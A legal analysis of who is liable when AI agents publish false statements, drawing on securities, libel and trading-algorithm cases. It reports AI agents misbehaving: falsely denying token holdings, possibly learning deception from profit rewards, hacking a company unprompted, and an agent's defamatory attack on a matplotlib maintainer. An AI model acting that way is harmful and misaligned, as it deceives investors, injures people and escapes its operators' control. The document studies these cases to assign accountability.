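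The line of reasoning in the log is more tempting evidence because it reads like a confession, but it isn't any employee's reasoning, and it may not even describe how the model produced the post. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* makes a related point about criminal law, where a corporation's guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". It adds that an AI agent's intent would be mostly opaque even if the law recognised one. Opacity is the lesser problem, because a language model's prompts, tool calls and written reasoning are often easier to recover than a person's thoughts. Investors can use these records to show what the operator asked for and saw. If she read the line about denying the holding and let the post stand, they have the proof of knowledge they need.

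Imputation also has an adverse-interest exception. A legal agent's knowledge is not imputed to the principal when the agent acts against the principal and solely for his own or someone else's purposes. If the trader had secretly bought the shares with stolen money, the fund could argue that his knowledge should not be imputed to it. An operator might make the same argument about an AI agent that pursued goals nobody gave it. Accepting that argument would protect operators when their agents are least under control. The argument also fits the facts badly, because a false denial that supports the price of the operator's own shares benefits the operator.

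The exception fits better when an outsider has steered the agent into promoting the outsider's token, because the agent was then serving someone other than its principal. But under the Restatement, a principal cannot use the exception against people who dealt with the principal in good faith. Followers who traded because of the post would presumably claim that protection, though reading a post does not ordinarily count as dealing with someone.

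### The programmer's knowledge: *Quoine v. B2C2*

Singapore's highest court has considered whose knowledge counts when software acts alone. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and, by its technology chief's estimate, did about 98% of the market-making there, which means constantly offering to buy and sell so that the market stays active. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its quoting program. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Over six days the existing orders dwindled.

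On 19 April so few orders remained that Quoine's system wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. Almost all the remaining sellers were programs. One belonged to B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. When there were too few orders, the software used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market price of about 0.04. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, instead of the 12 or so it would have received at the market price.

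Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, which can undo a contract if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew about it, or in some cases should have known. But nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal examined what the programmer knew and intended. B2C2's software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the majority traced the trades back to the person who had written the rule behind them, B2C2 director Maxime Boonen. They asked whether, when he set the fallback price, he knew or had reason to know that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. They would also have counted anything he or others running the software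 learned later, up to the time of the trades.

Boonen passed this test. He had inserted a fallback price mainly to keep the program running when it had no data, and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had first set it at "a very high number" of bitcoin per ether, then reduced it to 50 and later to 10. The majority thought he would have had to foresee a "perfect storm" to know of the customers' mistake. B2C2 won its contract claim by four votes to one, with damages to be decided later, but lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it.

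The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. He thought the majority had considered the wrong moment, and he would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen's email to Quoine at 6:15 the next morning, about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", made that question easy to answer. The majority disregarded the email because it was evidence of what he knew after the trades. Mance thought it showed that B2C2 had recognised a fundamental error at once and wanted to keep the windfall anyway.

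Mance had the better argument on fairness, because B2C2 lost nothing it had really expected to get from the bargain. The majority offered traders more certainty, which is valuable when one program may resell within seconds what it has just bought from another. The programmer test is weaker authority than it first appears, because the majority had already concluded that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about a term of the contract, and that was enough to defeat the main version of the defence.

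### When nobody wrote the rule

Boonen could explain in court why he had typed 10, but when a language model falsely denies a holding, nobody has typed anything comparable. The developer trained the model on enormous amounts of text, the operator may have written only a few paragraphs about the agent's personality and goals, and the agent may have written some of its notes itself.

The majority in *Quoine* emphasised that the software was deterministic, but making a language model deterministic wouldn't solve the problem. A developer can configure many models to give nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time. The operator still wouldn't have chosen that answer or known what it would be. Boonen's knowledge was a sensible test because he had written the rule and understood it, but repeatable output alone doesn't give anyone that understanding.

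The trial judge in *Quoine* said that for a simple machine such as a kitchen blender, the relevant knowledge is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and switches it on, while for trading software it is the programmer's. He expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

Two parts of the majority's test can still apply to a posting agent. The majority expected a programmer to foresee only the type of mistake, not the exact mistake. It also took into account what the person running the program learned after writing it. A court could therefore ask whether an operator knew that her agent tended to misstate its holdings and kept it running to profit from that. This would not cover an operator who had never considered that her agent might do so.

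More operators would be liable under Mance's approach. Almost any honest operator who saw her agent deny a holding would know that the post was false, so applying his test to damages would come close to liability without fault. The test better suits a narrower remedy. Mance wanted to reverse a windfall, and a court could likewise make an operator give up what she gained from her agent's false post without making her repay everyone who lost money.

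### The vanishing defendant

Joe Hall calls the wider problem the "vanishing defendant" in the title of a June 2026 article in Law360, a legal news service. According to Davis Polk, he argues that securities law works only if courts can trace events to particular people and judge what those people intended and controlled. When an agent makes and carries out its own plans over a long period, there may be no person whose intent fits what happened. Davis Polk reports that he extends the argument in a later article to market manipulation, a doctrine he describes as built around an actor who means to mislead the market.

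In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks what could replace scienter when no person is behind a financial crime, drawing on a real incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) also describes scienter as harder to analyse when no individual formed the intent. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) gives an example closer to false posts, in which a founder has an unsupervised AI agent forecast his start-up's growth and prepare an investor pitch. Kolt asks whether glowing forecasts would be fraudulent misrepresentation, and notes that it would be difficult to hold the founder vicariously liable.

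In 2021, Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and Siegfried Stiehl raised a more technical version of the problem in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, which concerns trading systems that learn by trial and error. A system rewarded only for profit might learn that misleading orders are profitable, even if no one programmed it to manipulate the market. They argued that the opacity of such systems undermines legal tests based on intent and causation.

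An agent that can both post and trade could also learn to deny its holdings before selling if its developer trains it on trading profits. El and Zou's experiments with rewards for persuasion make this plausible. But a person chose the reward, and someone who trains an agent on profit alone, gives it an audience and never tests what it says has taken a fairly obvious risk, particularly now that researchers have published such results.

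Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford, reject the idea that an AI agent's autonomy defeats the law. Jones Walker summarises their argument that the difficulty disappears "once legal intent is understood functionally rather than metaphysically". Courts can't look inside a defendant's mind, so they infer intent from conduct, and they attribute it to companies, which have no minds. This is a good answer to the claim that courts can't handle intent without a confession, but it is less convincing when nobody connected with the agent had a bad purpose to infer. Companies get their intent from people, which is why the Fifth Circuit looked for a particular official.

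A simpler reply to Hall is that recklessness and negligence already cover much careless deployment. An operator who ignores repeated warnings can have scienter, the SEC can act against a careless seller under section 17(a), and the FTC doesn't need to prove fault. These cases usually still have a defendant, because somebody set the agent running. The real gap is for investors harmed by an operator who was careless but not reckless. That gap is older than AI, since Nay's customers faced it in 1976. AI agents make it more important, because more falsehoods will come from carelessness and fewer from deliberate lies.

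Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, both of Yale Law School, argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that AI programs have no intentions, so the law should judge their conduct by objective standards and hold the people and companies that use them responsible. A court could ask whether the operator had taken reasonable care, or could treat the operator as intending the foreseeable results of deploying the agent. They also argue that replacing a human with a machine should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

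That principle seems right, but it would help investors less under Rule 10b-5 than it might appear. A fund isn't liable for securities fraud when its human press officer makes an honest, careless mistake, so treating an AI agent the same way wouldn't make the fund liable. Courts also can't easily replace scienter with reasonable care, because in *Hochfelder* the Supreme Court derived the scienter requirement from the words of the statute, which only Congress can change. Ayres and Balkin's proposal could do more in areas such as libel, where judges can already apply a negligence standard.

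### Lessons from libel

Libel law also requires different levels of fault depending on who sues. Public figures must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, while private individuals usually need to prove only negligence. People have begun suing AI companies under both standards, and the best-known ruling so far is *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025).

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said the suit accused Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon found that this was untrue and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. ChatGPT had warned of possible errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim, so the judge did not think a reasonable reader in his position would have taken it as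 fact. As a public figure, Walters also needed evidence that OpenAI knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and he had none. He had not shown negligence or recoverable damages either.

Walters argued that a careful company would not release a system it knew made false statements about people. The judge thought that accepting this argument would make OpenAI liable without fault, since no developer can eliminate every error. Operators of AI agents that post publicly will probably cite that reasoning, because they too know in general that their models produce false statements.

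Operators should have a weaker defense than OpenAI had. OpenAI could not check every sentence ChatGPT might produce about every person in the world. An operator whose agent posts about its own wallet can, with little effort, check a handful of claims against a balance she already has, so reasonable care requires more of her. Warnings may also protect her less. The journalist who used ChatGPT had the lawsuit in front of him and could see the mistake, but a follower who doesn't know the wallet's address can't check the agent's claim.

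The suits by the activist Robby Starbuck are a closer comparison for an operator who has received complaints. Before he sued Google, he sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot had falsely linked him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol and that similar falsehoods continued for months after he complained. Meta settled that August, so no court ruled on his claim. Such complaints matter for public figures because a company that knows its chatbot is repeating a specific falsehood can no longer say it had no reason to doubt the statement. Starbuck had to find and report the falsehoods himself, but people misled about an agent's wallet may not learn that there was anything to report until the operator has sold.

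## Enforcement against trading algorithms and robo-advisers

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have brought a case over a false statement that an AI agent wrote and published by itself. But US authorities have punished people and firms over trading software for more than a decade, and those cases are the best available guide to what an operator can expect. Some defendants built programs to deceive other traders, some failed to control their programs, and others described them inaccurately. Most of the firms settled without admitting or denying the findings, so the cases are better evidence of how regulators read the law than of how a court would.

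### Programs built to deceive

In August 2011 a futures trader named Michael Coscia began spoofing, which means placing an order with the intention of cancelling it before anyone can accept it. Congress had banned the practice a year earlier. Coscia used two programs he had commissioned, Flash Trader and Quote Trader. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017) describes how they traded copper futures. They first offered five contracts for sale at slightly above the market price. They then placed much larger orders to buy, at prices that climbed towards the offer. Other traders saw what looked like strong demand, and the five contracts sold. The programs then placed large orders to sell, totalling 184 contracts, to push the price down, and bought five contracts back for slightly less. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. The programs repeated it tens of thousands of times in about ten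 weeks and made Coscia $1.4 million.

Prosecutors had to prove that Coscia intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them. Cancellations alone would not have shown this, because high-frequency traders, by Coscia's own figure, cancel 98% of their orders. But Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Consistent with that request, the programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or when one was partly filled, or when the small order was filled.

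The trading records matched the code. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. Just 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders.

In a deposition, the CFTC's lawyers asked Coscia why the programs cancelled large orders that were about to fill but not small ones. He replied, "That's just how it was programmed." This answer didn't help him, because he had ordered the program and Park could tell the jury what he had asked for. The operator of an AI agent might give a similar answer, but a written instruction to "place large orders as decoys" would show what the operator had asked for, as Park's testimony did for Coscia.

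The evidence would be much weaker if an agent learned to spoof by itself through trial and error. Its fill rates might match Coscia's, but they would show only what the software did. Prosecutors would still have to prove that a person intended the spoofing, perhaps with messages showing that the operator had noticed the pattern and kept the agent running because it made money.

The jury convicted Coscia on every count of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. On appeal he argued that his orders were real because anyone quick enough could have accepted them. The Seventh Circuit replied that he deceived others by creating a false appearance of supply and demand. It also distinguished spoofing from lawful orders that a trader cancels only if something happens later. The same distinction is useful for judging statements. If an agent posts "I'm holding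 this for years" and sells the next day, it may have been honest if it sold because of bad news, but not if it already had instructions to sell that day.

Under the ruling, the commodities fraud statute requires fraudulent intent but no false statement, so an operator could commit this crime through an agent that trades and never posts. Coscia's immediate audience was also largely software. Park understood the aim as getting "a reaction from the other algorithms", and the firms behind those algorithms testified about their losses. If one agent's false post leads other agents to trade, that agent's operator probably can't escape a fraud charge by arguing that no human read the post.

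The SEC proved intent in a similar way in its first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm, Athena Capital Research. Nasdaq sets each share's closing price in an auction at the end of the day. When buy orders exceed sell orders, it invites traders to fill the gap. Athena would offer to sell in the auction, then buy the shares it needed in the ordinary market. A program code-named Gravy did much of this buying in the last two seconds before the auction, which pushed up the price Athena was about to sell at. When sell orders exceeded buy orders, Athena did the reverse.

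The SEC (2014) found that between June and December 2009 Athena accounted for more than 70% of Nasdaq's trading in the affected stocks in the seconds before the close. The SEC's announcement gives the number of stocks as thousands in one place and tens of thousands in another. Nasdaq lists only a few thousand companies, so the larger figure presumably counts the same stocks on different days. Athena paid a $1 million penalty for violating Rule 10b-5, which requires scienter.

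Mayer Brown's *US SEC Brings First Enforcement Action For Market Manipulation Through High-Frequency Trading* (2014) quotes the emails the SEC used as evidence. After Gravy had bought too little to move a price, one manager wrote, "make sure we always do our gravy with enough size". When Nasdaq later sent an automated warning that it would report suspicious orders near the close, Athena's chief technology officer forwarded it with the comment, "Let's make sure we don't kill the golden goose." These emails are strong evidence because they show managers adjusting the program to get the effect the SEC called manipulation. An operator who tells an agent that its last post "didn't move the price enough" creates the same kind of record.

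Mayer Brown advised trading firms to record the legitimate reasons for their strategies, because intent can be hard to disprove later. This advice is also sensible for operators of AI agents, provided a person writes the record before the agent acts.

### Failures of control

On 1 August 2012, software at the brokerage Knight Capital made unintended trades for 45 minutes, costing the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to an incomplete software update. When Knight updated the program that sent its orders to the market, a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on, so the eighth server ran the old function.

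Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled a customer's order. Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in 2005 and never retested Power Peg. When customer orders carrying the reused signal reached the eighth server, Power Peg therefore kept trading long after it had filled them. It made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in response to 212 customer orders. Knight's engineers then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

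Nobody at Knight intended this, and the SEC did not have to prove intent. It relied on the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in 2010 for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. Such a broker must have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and any that exceed preset credit or capital limits. It must also describe those controls in writing and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. The SEC called Knight's violation willful, which here means only that the firm knew what it was doing, even if it did not know it was breaking a rule. The SEC imposed a $12 million penalty and required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

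Before the market opened that morning, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them. In a fraud case, unread emails would be weak evidence of what anyone knew, as the newspaper's own files were in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. The emails still counted against Knight under the market access rule, because the SEC thought a reasonable firm would have monitored them. An operator who never looks at her agent's logs can therefore be liable under a rule about controls, though usually not under a rule about intent.

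The SEC also criticised Knight for learning too little from earlier errors. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send bad orders for other reasons. The operator of an AI agent could easily respond as narrowly, by correcting a wrong balance the agent posted for one wallet without preventing it from misstating others.

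The market access rule has two large gaps when applied to AI agents that post public statements. It binds brokers, so someone who connects an agent to a brokerage account has no duties under it, although the broker must control the orders the agent sends. It also covers only orders. A broker's limits should stop an agent that tries to buy a billion dollars' worth of shares, but there may be no check on an agent's false post that it has sold everything.

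The SEC took a similar approach in January 2025 to Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades mainly by computer model. By March 2019, employees knew of weaknesses in the models that could harm clients, such as staff being able to change settings without approval. Two Sigma did not fix the problem until August 2023. In the meantime, one of its researchers altered more than a dozen models, and the firm made trades it otherwise would not have made. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost money and paid $90 million in penalties. The SEC's charges included breaching its duty under the negligence provisions of the Advisers Act, failing to supervise, and separately violating whistleblower protections.

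Prosecutors and the SEC charged the researcher, Jian Wu, with fraud in September 2025. Two Sigma had to pay even though the alleged wrongdoer had acted without its permission, because it had known for years that such changes were possible. A fund that knowingly lets strangers' messages alter its agent's memory file has a comparable weakness. But Two Sigma owed duties to clients whose money it managed, and a hobbyist has no such clients.

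### Hidden stakes and misdescribed software

A dark pool is a private trading platform that hides orders until a trade takes place, so that large investors can buy or sell without moving the price against themselves. Pipeline Trading Systems opened one in 2004. It promised customers "natural" trading opportunities, which they would have understood to mean trades with other investors. It also told its sales staff to say that no Pipeline trading desk was trying to exploit customers' orders.

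According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Pipeline Trading Systems LLC* (2011), Pipeline's parent company owned a trading firm that took part in about 80% of the volume in Pipeline's pool between 2004 and 2009. The affiliate tried to work out whether a customer was buying or selling, traded in the same direction elsewhere, and then filled the customer's order. Pipeline renamed the affiliate and later moved its business to a new company to hide the connection. Its director of research suggested that the name "should sound like a technology firm".

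Some of Pipeline's misleading statements contained accurate numbers. In March 2006 it announced that it had traded a record 26,639,000 shares the day before, and its president said that traders were finding "natural liquidity". But trading between customers had fallen that day, and the affiliate accounted for the whole increase. An AI agent would mislead in the same way if it announced record trading in a token without mentioning that its operator's other wallets did most of the trading.

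On the advice of lawyers, Pipeline had disclosed in most customer agreements that unnamed affiliates might trade in the pool. The SEC still charged it, because "might" understated the trading of a firm that was on one side of most trades. The charge was under section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which requires only negligence. The SEC had therefore rejected a warning much like Andrew Left's years before his trial, although in a settlement. The Trade's *SEC fines Pipeline for “misleading” institutions over use of prop desk* reports a $1 million fine for the firm and fines of $100,000 each for its chief executive, Fred Federspiel, and chairman, Alfred Berkeley.

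The affiliate lost about $19.7 million on its trading from 2004 to 2006. It made trading profits later, but its expenses exceeded them over its life. Pipeline also paid the affiliate's traders partly according to whether customers had received good prices. But customers had chosen the pool believing that they would mostly trade with one another, so Pipeline could not answer the charge by arguing that it had gained little or had tried to treat them fairly. Similarly, an operator's stake in its agent's wallet may still matter even if the wallet loses money.

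ITG, another dark pool operator, called itself an "agency-only" broker, meaning that it traded for customers and never for itself. In the SEC's (2015) order against it, ITG admitted that it ran a secret trading desk, Project Omega, between April 2010 and July 2011. For about the first eight months, Omega's programs used live feeds of customers' orders. Omega also chose brokers it wanted to trade with and made sure that their orders were set to accept the less favourable end of the range between the best buy and sell prices, which let it keep the whole difference.

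ITG's compliance department had forbidden much of this in memos in April and June 2010, which stated that Omega would have no access to customers' orders. But the executive in charge of Omega kept his previous responsibilities, including the dark pool, and Omega's designated supervisor spent most of his time working on algorithms for customers. Like the written rules for the Manifold trio, the memos left people able to do what was forbidden. Removing Omega's access to the data would have been more effective than telling its staff not to use it.

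The SEC charged ITG under section 17(a)(2) and (3), which require only negligence. NYU's enforcement database lists an $18 million penalty, plus $2,081,304 in trading revenue that ITG had to give up and $256,532 in interest. ITG had considered Omega an "experiment" and capped its open positions at $500,000, yet the penalty was nearly nine times the revenue. The penalty was also 18 times what Pipeline paid for a scheme that lasted far longer. The most likely reason is that ITG used customers' live orders, while Pipeline's affiliate mostly had to guess at them.

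In January 2017 the SEC charged Citadel Securities under section 17(a)(2) over how two of its algorithms, FastFill and SmartProvide, handled orders. The firm handles orders that retail brokers receive from ordinary investors. It had suggested to those brokers that it would either fill each order at the best price it could see or try to get that price in the market. Between late 2007 and early 2010, the two algorithms did neither in some cases where one of Citadel's data feeds showed a better price than another. Citadel paid $22.6 million, including a $16 million penalty.

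Citadel's description may have been accurate for most of its orders, but it was false for those that went through the two algorithms, and the SEC needed to prove only carelessness. An operator could make the same mistake by writing in her agent's profile that it "never trades within a day of posting". The claim becomes false if she later adds a tool that trades automatically when prices fall, even if she has forgotten that the profile mentions trading.

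### Robo-advisers

A robo-adviser is a firm that gives investment advice or manages portfolios mainly through software. It is legally an investment adviser and owes duties to its clients, which makes it easier for regulators to pursue than most operators of AI agents that post publicly. The SEC brought each case below at least partly under Advisers Act provisions that require proof only of negligence, and all five firms settled.

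| Firm | What the SEC found | What the firm paid |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront (2018) | It said it monitored all client accounts for trades that would cancel a tax benefit, but it didn't | $250,000 |
| Hedgeable (2018) | It compared its performance with competitors' using less than 4% of its client accounts, which had above-average returns | $80,000 |
| Wahed Invest (2022) | It advertised funds of its own that did not exist, and promised to rebalance clients' portfolios but didn't | $300,000 |
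| Charles Schwab (2022) | It presented its portfolios' large cash holdings as the result of a disciplined method, though its own data showed that the cash would usually reduce returns | $187 million |
| Betterment (2023) | It misdescribed an automated tax service and failed to tell clients about changes and faults in it | $9 million |

Schwab's case is the closest to an undisclosed stake. Its robo-adviser charged no advisory fee but put part of each client's portfolio in cash. A Schwab bank lent out that cash and kept the difference between what borrowers paid and what clients received, so the company earned more when the software recommended more cash. About $52 million of the $187 million was profits and interest, and the rest was a penalty. Disclosing the cash percentage would not have been enough, because clients also needed to know why it was so high. The same is true of an agent that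 accurately lists its tokens but doesn't mention that its operator collects a fee on every trade.

Wahed had a similar conflict of interest. When it finally launched its own fund in 2019, it used clients' money to start the fund without telling them that it had an interest in doing so. It also advertised that its investments complied with Islamic law but had no written procedures to make sure they continued to comply.

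The faults in Betterment's tax service are more like an AI agent's honest mistake. The service was supposed to sell investments at a loss when this would reduce a client's tax bill. Betterment told clients how often the software checked for these losses, then reduced the frequency without telling them. A coding error also stopped the service from working for some clients. Together the problems cost more than 25,000 accounts about $4 million in possible tax savings, or roughly $160 each. Nobody had set out to cheat anyone, but the firm's description no longer matched its software, which was enough for enforcement against an adviser.

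Wealthfront's false statement also concerned a tax service. If an investor sells shares at a loss and buys nearly identical ones within 30 days, known as a wash sale, US tax law disallows the loss. Wealthfront told clients that it watched for wash sales, but for more than three years it didn't. Wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts enrolled in the service.

The SEC also found that Wealthfront had broken a 1961 rule against client testimonials in advisers' advertisements by reposting tweets in which clients praised it. The reposts broke the rule even if the clients' praise was sincere. This is good support for the view that an adviser answers for posts it republishes, including posts by its own AI agent. It is weaker support for holding anyone else responsible, because the rule applied only to advisers. The SEC has since replaced the ban with a rule that allows testimonials if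 the adviser discloses any payment and conflicts of interest.

Wealthfront had also paid bloggers for sending it new clients, without the disclosures and paperwork that the SEC then required. The payments gave the bloggers a hidden reason to praise the firm. If an adviser paid the operator of a popular AI agent for each follower who opened an account, the current rule would generally require a clear disclosure of the payment with the endorsement, even if the agent wrote it.

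### False claims about using AI

In March 2024 the SEC announced its first cases against investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI. Delphia, a Toronto firm, claimed that it fed clients' data into AI that could predict which companies were "about to make it big", but it had not built such a system. Delphia admitted this when SEC examiners raised it in 2021, yet it kept making false claims in its marketing until 2023. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not back this up. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, both under provisions that require only negligence.

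Delphia's conduct after the examination was worse than careless. It resembles that of Peter Aaron, the supervisor who promised to stop his salesmen's false claims and didn't. The SEC nevertheless accepted negligence charges and a modest penalty, as it often does in settlements, so a negligence charge doesn't show that the SEC could have proved only negligence.

Albert Saniger, who founded Nate in 2018 and ran it as chief executive, faced much more serious charges. Nate offered a shopping app that was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any website. The company dissolved in January 2023. In April 2025 the SEC sued Saniger for fraud, and federal prosecutors in New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million from investors by claiming that AI completed nearly all purchases without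 human help. According to prosecutors, the true share was effectively zero, and contractors in the Philippines completed the orders by hand.

Prosecutors must prove that Saniger intended to deceive investors. Much of the evidence they described concerns what he could see inside the company. They alleged that he restricted employees' access to a dashboard showing the real rate of automation. If a jury accepts that, it would be strong evidence of intent, because a chief executive has little reason to hide a number he believes matches what he told investors.

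In all three cases, the false claim was about how much the software did. Claims of this kind can also move the price of a token, as GOAT's fall after Truth Terminal's typo showed. If an operator secretly typed a bot's posts, claimed the bot wrote them, and sold tokens to people who believed it, the charges against Saniger would be a fairly close model for a prosecution.

### Crypto trading bots

In 2024 the FBI created a crypto token called NexFundAI, with a website and a company that claimed to combine finance and AI. Agents posing as its backers approached so-called market makers and asked for help with trading. Several of these firms offered wash trading, in which someone buys from themselves to make a token look popular, and used bots to do it. (Wash trading is unrelated to the wash sales that Wealthfront failed to monitor.) In October 2024 federal prosecutors in Boston announced charges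 against 18 people and companies, including four market makers, and the SEC filed civil cases.

The evidence resembled Park's testimony against Coscia, except that the defendants supplied it themselves. An employee of one firm, CLS Global, told the undercover agents that its algorithm traded with itself from several wallets so that nobody would notice. CLS Global pleaded guilty in January 2025, and a judge later ordered it to pay about $428,000 and barred it from US crypto markets during three years of probation.

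Gotbit, the best known of the market makers, kept spreadsheets that separated the volume its bots created from genuine trading. Its founder, Aleksei Andriunin, described the business in a 2019 interview. He was living in Portugal when police arrested him, and he pleaded guilty in the United States in March 2025. A judge sentenced him to eight months in prison, and Gotbit gave up about $23 million in cryptocurrency.

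Wire fraud, one of the charges against Andriunin, matters particularly for AI agents that promote memecoins because it doesn't have to involve a security. It requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception and an intent to defraud. The SEC's view that memecoins are outside securities law therefore doesn't protect an operator who deliberately has an agent lie to sell one. That view does help careless operators, because they lack the intent that wire fraud requires and the SEC's negligence provisions don't cover the token.

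### How regulators might approach an agent's own post

Authorities did not treat the software as the wrongdoer in any of these cases, and they rarely had to ask whether it had decided anything. They charged Coscia for the program he ordered, Knight for lacking controls, and Betterment for a description that was no longer true. If an AI agent posted a false statement, a regulator would probably look for something similar that a person or firm had done or failed to do.

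If a registered adviser's agent falsely denied holding a share, the SEC could build on its cases against Wealthfront and Betterment. It would argue that the firm had published a false statement to clients and had failed to take reasonable care to prevent it. It would matter little whether a person or a model wrote the statement. If a broker's agent both posted and traded, the SEC could also examine the broker's controls on the agent's orders, as it did in its case against Knight.

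A hobbyist is harder to pursue because the SEC would have to prove scienter unless she was selling securities. Its best proof would resemble the evidence in *Coscia* and Athena: instructions to the agent, complaints about posts that failed to move the price, or changes that made the agent more misleading. An operator who wrote three vague sentences of instructions and never looked at the results leaves investigators much less evidence.

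Regulators have not yet brought a case, but this is only weak evidence that they think such posts are lawful. Carberry, Little and Pell (2014), in *SEC Announces First-Ever Market Manipulation Case Against High-Frequency Trading Firm*, noted that the SEC charged Athena about five years after the trading. They suggested that the volume of trading data had slowed the SEC down, or that it had only recently begun to pay attention. US agencies generally have five years to seek civil penalties, so an agency that found a violation in Truth Terminal's October 2024 posts about GOAT could seek penalties until October 2029.

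## Finding the operator, proving the loss and collecting

An investor with a good claim over an agent's false post still has to find someone to sue. The agent's profile may show only the agent's name, and the operator can stay hidden even when many people are looking.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from MJ Rathbun, the OpenClaw agent that then published a personal attack on him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes how the agent searched the internet for information about him, mixed it with invented details, and accused him of prejudice and of protecting his "little fiefdom". He counted about a quarter of the online comments he saw as siding with the agent.

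At first nobody claimed the agent. GitHub's public records showed that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was posting, but it doesn't identify the operator or rule out that a person had told the agent to retaliate. Shambaugh asked anyone claiming to be the operator to send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts, which only someone in control of the account could do.

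The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything it did. They denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. They said that when the agent reported the angry reaction, they replied only "you should act more professional". They left it running for six more days.

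Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. These are careful guesses, and he can't verify the operator's story. In a lawsuit, whether the operator was at fault could depend on which of the first two explanations is true.

Someone also created a crypto token called RATHBUN an hour or two after the story began to spread on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. Shambaugh thinks opportunistic strangers did it, and he is probably right, but an operator who wanted to profit from the attack could have done the same.

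### What records can reveal

Shambaugh had to rely on public data and the operator's willingness to talk. A plaintiff in a US court can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the judge for permission to subpoena companies that may know who Doe is. US law protects anonymous speech, so many courts first require the plaintiff to try to notify the speaker and to produce some evidence for the claim. Regulators can subpoena records before they sue anyone, and prosecutors can get search warrants.

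| Who holds the records | What they may show | Common obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| The platform | The account's email address and phone number, and the internet address behind each log-in | False details; federal privacy law generally stops platforms from giving private messages to civil plaintiffs |
| The model provider | Who paid, what the prompts were, and whether an output matches the post | Providers often delete prompts within weeks; an open model on the operator's own computer leaves no such record |
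| The hosting company | Who rented the server, and sometimes the agent's memory files | The operator may own the computer |
| The blockchain | Every transfer into and out of the wallet | It lists addresses and not names |
| A crypto exchange | The identity documents and bank account of a customer who cashed out | Some exchanges are abroad or check nobody's identity |

The model provider's logs are the most useful for proving fault, because they may contain an instruction such as "deny the holding". Courts can order companies to produce such logs. In a copyright suit by news publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with the users' names removed. But MJ Rathbun's operator used several providers, so a plaintiff would have had to subpoena each of them quickly and combine their partial logs in chronological order.

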